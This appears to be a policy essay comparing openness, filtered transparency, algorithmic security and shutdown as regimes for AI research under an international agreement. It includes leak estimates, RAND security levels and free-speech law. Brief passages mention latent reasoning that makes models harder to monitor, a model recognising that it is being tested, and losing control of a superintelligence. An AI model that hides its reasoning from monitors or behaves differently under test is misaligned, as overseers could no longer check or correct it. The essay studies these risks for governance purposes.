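Under total research transparency, companies train models and run experiments in special research data centres. A closed database holds the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items, and no human may look inside it. Everything else, including the code and the models' chains of thought, goes into a second database, from which anyone may request anything. Members of the public can also buy computing time at these centres and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

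To protect the weights, the operators limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, auction the bandwidth, and publish a copy of everything that leaves. At that rate, a research paper takes about a second to send, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take almost 12 days even if a thief had the whole connection. The limit makes theft slow and conspicuous, but the site would still need other defences.

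Under filtered transparency, the researchers and the chips are inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Finished weights are sent out to the data centres that serve customers, and reports are sent out once both sides have approved and redacted them. The researchers can also leave to go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to come from them.

Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on the site without leaving or sending messages out, and only model weights can leave. Even a redacted report would be a risk, because someone could hide data in its wording. The two governments would have to trust their auditors about most of what happened inside.

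The last option is to shut down large-scale AI research, as the governments in the *AI 2040* scenario do for about six months in 2029. Inspectors would count chips and visit buildings but wouldn't need to see any algorithms. This option is compatible only with Plan S, the longer shutdown.

| Option | Who sees the research | What may leave the site | Effect on the choice of designs |
|---|---|---|---|
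| Total research transparency | Anyone who asks | Almost everything; weights go only to guarded data centres | Outsiders can test a design and attack the safety case for it |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; the public may get redacted reports | Weights, approved reports and people | A fairly small group has to find every flaw |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on site | Weights | Outsiders can't check the group's verdict |
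| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research has stopped | Nothing new | Governments postpone the choice |

The critic's scheme falls between filtered transparency and algorithmic security. Cleared researchers could apparently still go home in the evening, but talking about their work would be a crime.

### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project guesses that covert projects would obtain about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress under total research transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. The first figure is below 100 because some progress consists of huge datasets, which are hard to pass on. The group calls these estimates very rough and, because its staff are not security experts, would like such experts to make better ones. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, it adds that its team members had different intuitions about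 covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Suppose that permitted research makes training ten times as efficient. To turn the leak estimates into gains, assume that leaks scale with the logarithm of progress, so that a project which obtains half the progress gets the square root of ten. This assumption is only for illustration. It gives

covert project's gain = 10^(share leaked)

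| Option | Share leaked | Covert project's gain | Equivalent progress at Ho and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 times | 18 months |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 times | 12 months |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 times | 4 months |

On these numbers, filtering delays a covert project by less than half a year, which is a modest gain in exchange for losing public scrutiny. Keeping everyone on site delays it by more than a year.

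But the table assumes that companies make the same discoveries under every option. If openness discouraged them from looking for better methods, and training became only five times as efficient, the covert project would gain a factor of about 2.9, roughly what it would gain from tenfold progress with filters. Openness would have to limit progress to a factor of about 1.6 to match algorithmic security. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on regulation to prevent new discoveries, rather than on keeping them secret. How well that regulation works could easily matter more than the choice between openness and filters.

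A covert project would also start far behind in computing power. According to a reply beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one branch of the scenario gives it the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, when the world has about 200 million. A 4.7-fold gain would make the hidden chips equivalent to about 2.3 million, or a little over 1 per cent of that stock. Leaks of ordinary progress are therefore tolerable for quite a while. Leaks would be much more dangerous if researchers found the sort of algorithm Byrnes expects, which would need hardly any chips.

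### What it takes to keep a method secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways a company can lose a method to outsiders and defines five levels of protection. The 20 experts consulted for it thought that every kind of adversary could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely at conferences. Some of the most valuable ideas are very compact, and somebody could give away one as important as the transformer's central mechanism in a conversation at a party.

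The highest level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It requires isolated, shielded buildings, cleared staff, living quarters on site and limits on travel, and it forbids working from home. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The buildings alone could take years to construct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that strict compartments are especially awkward for AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. They would be even more awkward for anyone judging a design, who needs to see its architecture, training data, rewards and test results together.

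Clearances and criminal penalties are only a small part of what it takes to keep out a determined state, so the critic's scheme would not do that. It is meant to stop methods from reaching anyone except the most capable rival, China, whose officials would already be in the building. That is a more realistic aim. A company could probably adopt RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and still operate much like a normal company. This level involves labelling sensitive documents, watching for unusual behaviour by staff and banning personal devices from research.

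Others may still make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the method of encryption now called RSA. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found the method independently and published it in 1977. The critic would gladly accept a four-year delay, and might get a longer one by discouraging the other researchers too. But a regulator couldn't assume that a method was unavailable to others just because its discoverers had kept it secret.

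### If every company sees every discovery

Openness might also change which designs companies want. At present, companies compete largely on their methods, so each has a reason to study latent reasoning, even if its staff would rather keep the reasoning readable, because a rival may study it anyway. Under total research transparency, rivals would see a new method at once and could use it too, so a company that made its models harder to monitor couldn't keep the advantage it gained. It could also see that no rival was seriously pursuing latent reasoning, and stop worrying about being left behind.

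Filtered transparency would restore the old incentive. A company that had invested in latent reasoning would even have a reason to persuade the auditors that the technique was less dangerous than it sounded.

Openness is an attractive way to channel research because a regulator doesn't have to identify the best design, but it works only against designs that developers already have some reason to avoid. It also removes part of the reward for inventing a design that is both safer and more efficient, since rivals could use it for free. An agreement that relied on openness would therefore need public money for research on promising designs.

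One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the argument leaves out the advantage of being first. Rivals could read about a method on the day it appeared, but they would still have to adapt their software and retrain their models. If that took three months, a design that cut costs by 30 per cent would give its inventor three months of higher profits. That is much less than secrecy might have brought, but it may still justify the research.

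Researchers also like to publish, and DeepMind and the early OpenAI more or less had to allow publication to attract scientists. A rule that everyone must publish could therefore make AI research more appealing. According to one commenter, Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project found this point compelling when an interviewer raised it, and agreed that the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation.

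Another participant expected companies to turn to research that others can't use, for instance because it depends on private data or special hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that less investment in algorithms would be welcome, and Plan A's regulators already prefer methods that are hard to copy. But a company could also tie latent reasoning to its own hardware, or to training data in the closed database. Keeping that data secret would then also preserve the company's advantage, so companies would again have an incentive to abandon readable text.

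### What governments would still want

The argument works less well for governments. A company gains little from a method that all its competitors have, but a government may want the capability itself, to break codes or design weapons, even if its rival has it too. A covert project could also collect everyone else's discoveries while publishing none of its own.

In the same discussion, one commenter argued that the United States and China would each gain power by developing AI beyond whatever level was best for both. If they became more afraid of AI, the commenter said, they would agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. A defender of a long pause replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

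The commenter's argument goes too far for the most dangerous systems, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains nothing by building one in secret. The argument is more convincing for systems slightly above the agreed limit, which a government might expect to control and find very useful. Openness would help to prevent secret work on such systems inside the declared research sites, because a cheat can't predict how thousands of outsiders will analyse the records. It wouldn't prevent that work at a hidden site, and the published results would give the researchers there ideas.

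### An algorithm that both governments know

Under the critic's scheme, both governments would still learn of any extremely efficient algorithm found in a jointly monitored laboratory, and either could run it in secret. Each could probably gather more hidden chips and expertise than any outsider could.

As a participant in the July discussion told the critic, the deal would then last only if each government refused to use the algorithm while knowing that the other might be using it. Refusing would take a much stronger belief in the danger than joining the deal did, because previously each side could check what the other was doing.

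The critic offered no way to keep the deal stable but still thought the delay worthwhile, because any extra time before the discovery might let somebody find a solution, however unlikely.

On the critic's own account, secrecy postpones the disaster without making it much less likely once the algorithm exists. Channelling would also end at that point, since a government racing in secret would presumably use the design that worked fastest, whatever the agreement favoured.

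Plan A copes no better with such a discovery. The AI Futures Project accepts that the discovery would go straight to any covert projects. The difference is how many people could use it. Suppose each of the two governments has a 10 per cent chance of running the algorithm in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 19 per cent, and the cumulative risk would reach one half in a little over three years. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it would reach one half in six months. If the algorithm is public and 1,000 other groups each have a 0.5 per cent chance, somebody will almost certainly run it within a year. Secrecy could therefore gain valuable time, but only if both governments were cautious, and fear of each other would make them less cautious.

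### Findings that nobody can take back

Since there are plausible arguments for both openness and secrecy, one commenter preferred whichever policy governments could reverse later. That favors secrecy, because governments could still publish a result after five years but couldn't undo its publication. Another commenter worried that a newly published training method might make dangerous the open-weight models people have already downloaded, which Plan A's protection of new weights wouldn't prevent. The worry is reasonable, because improving an existing model usually takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

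A waiting period before publication would partly address this. Researchers who find a security flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. A joint panel could use a similar period to examine a new AI method. But the delay works for software because the maker can fix the flaw in that time, and there is no such fix for an algorithm that makes AI too powerful. The delay would be useful only if the panel could keep the most dangerous discoveries secret for longer, which brings back the problem that both governments would know them.

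### Speech and the law

A defender of Plan A told the critic that banning discussion of certain ideas would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is bad for the usual reasons. The defender was still open to a stricter regime if there were enough political support and some way to limit the harm.

American courts might not allow a ban on publishing learning algorithms. willrinehart, a policy researcher, complains that proposals to pause AI don't mention the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or the case of Bernstein v. Department of Justice. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear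 the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, and the courts never settled the question. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise it again, and a treaty wouldn't help, because it can't override the US Constitution.

Security clearances have a firmer legal basis, since American courts have enforced secrecy agreements that government employees signed in return for access to secrets. But such agreements don't cover a graduate student who has a good idea at home and hasn't signed one.

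The Atomic Energy Act covers even that student, because it makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 a judge relied on the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar material had appeared elsewhere. Courts might accept a comparable law for a few AI methods if the government could show that they were as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb. The restrictions the critic wants would be far harder to defend, because they apply to teaching as well as publishing, across the leading edge of a whole field.

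### Judging designs under redaction

Secrecy would also leave fewer people able to find mistakes in a safety case. A METR employee writes in Planned Obsolescence that when METR assessed four AI companies, for months only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. Once the companies had finished redacting and the group could talk to more of its peers, many new considerations came up. METR kept one security exercise so confidential that the employee who ran it spent three weeks trying not to reveal anything in meetings with his own manager.

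This is one account by someone who favours openness, but it tells us something about filtered transparency, the option closest to METR's work. The colleagues who supplied the new ideas were available all along, but the rules prevented METR from asking them. The writer still calls total research transparency "a very tall order", because it would destroy extremely valuable company property and give up much of America's lead over China. The writer expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

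The critic doubts that publishing more research would change anybody's mind, because plenty of people understood the danger of AI twenty years ago and those who still deny it have had ample evidence. That may be true of the general question of whether AI is dangerous, but a regulator choosing between two designs needs people to notice specific errors, such as a test that the model could recognise as a test. Losing outside reviewers would therefore matter a great deal under channelling, but hardly at all under the blanket ban the critic prefers, since there would be no new designs to judge.

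Openness can hinder safety research, because companies that can't hide test results may avoid tests that could make them look bad. Making evidence public also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about its training data. Academics notice that its model seems cleverer than it should be and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about the fish near an ocean data centre. By the time the regulator works out what happened, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter thought that such a system might slow progress by half at best.

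Outsiders who want to judge a design mostly need to know how information flows through it, what training rewards, and how it did in every test, including the failures. They seldom need the full instructions for building it. Regulators could publish this information by default and withhold methods that make small amounts of hardware much more powerful, which the critic fears most. Scientists from universities and competing companies could read the withheld parts with a clearance. METR's experience suggests that this arrangement would still miss things, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

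Withholding only the most dangerous papers would also show people where to look. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.
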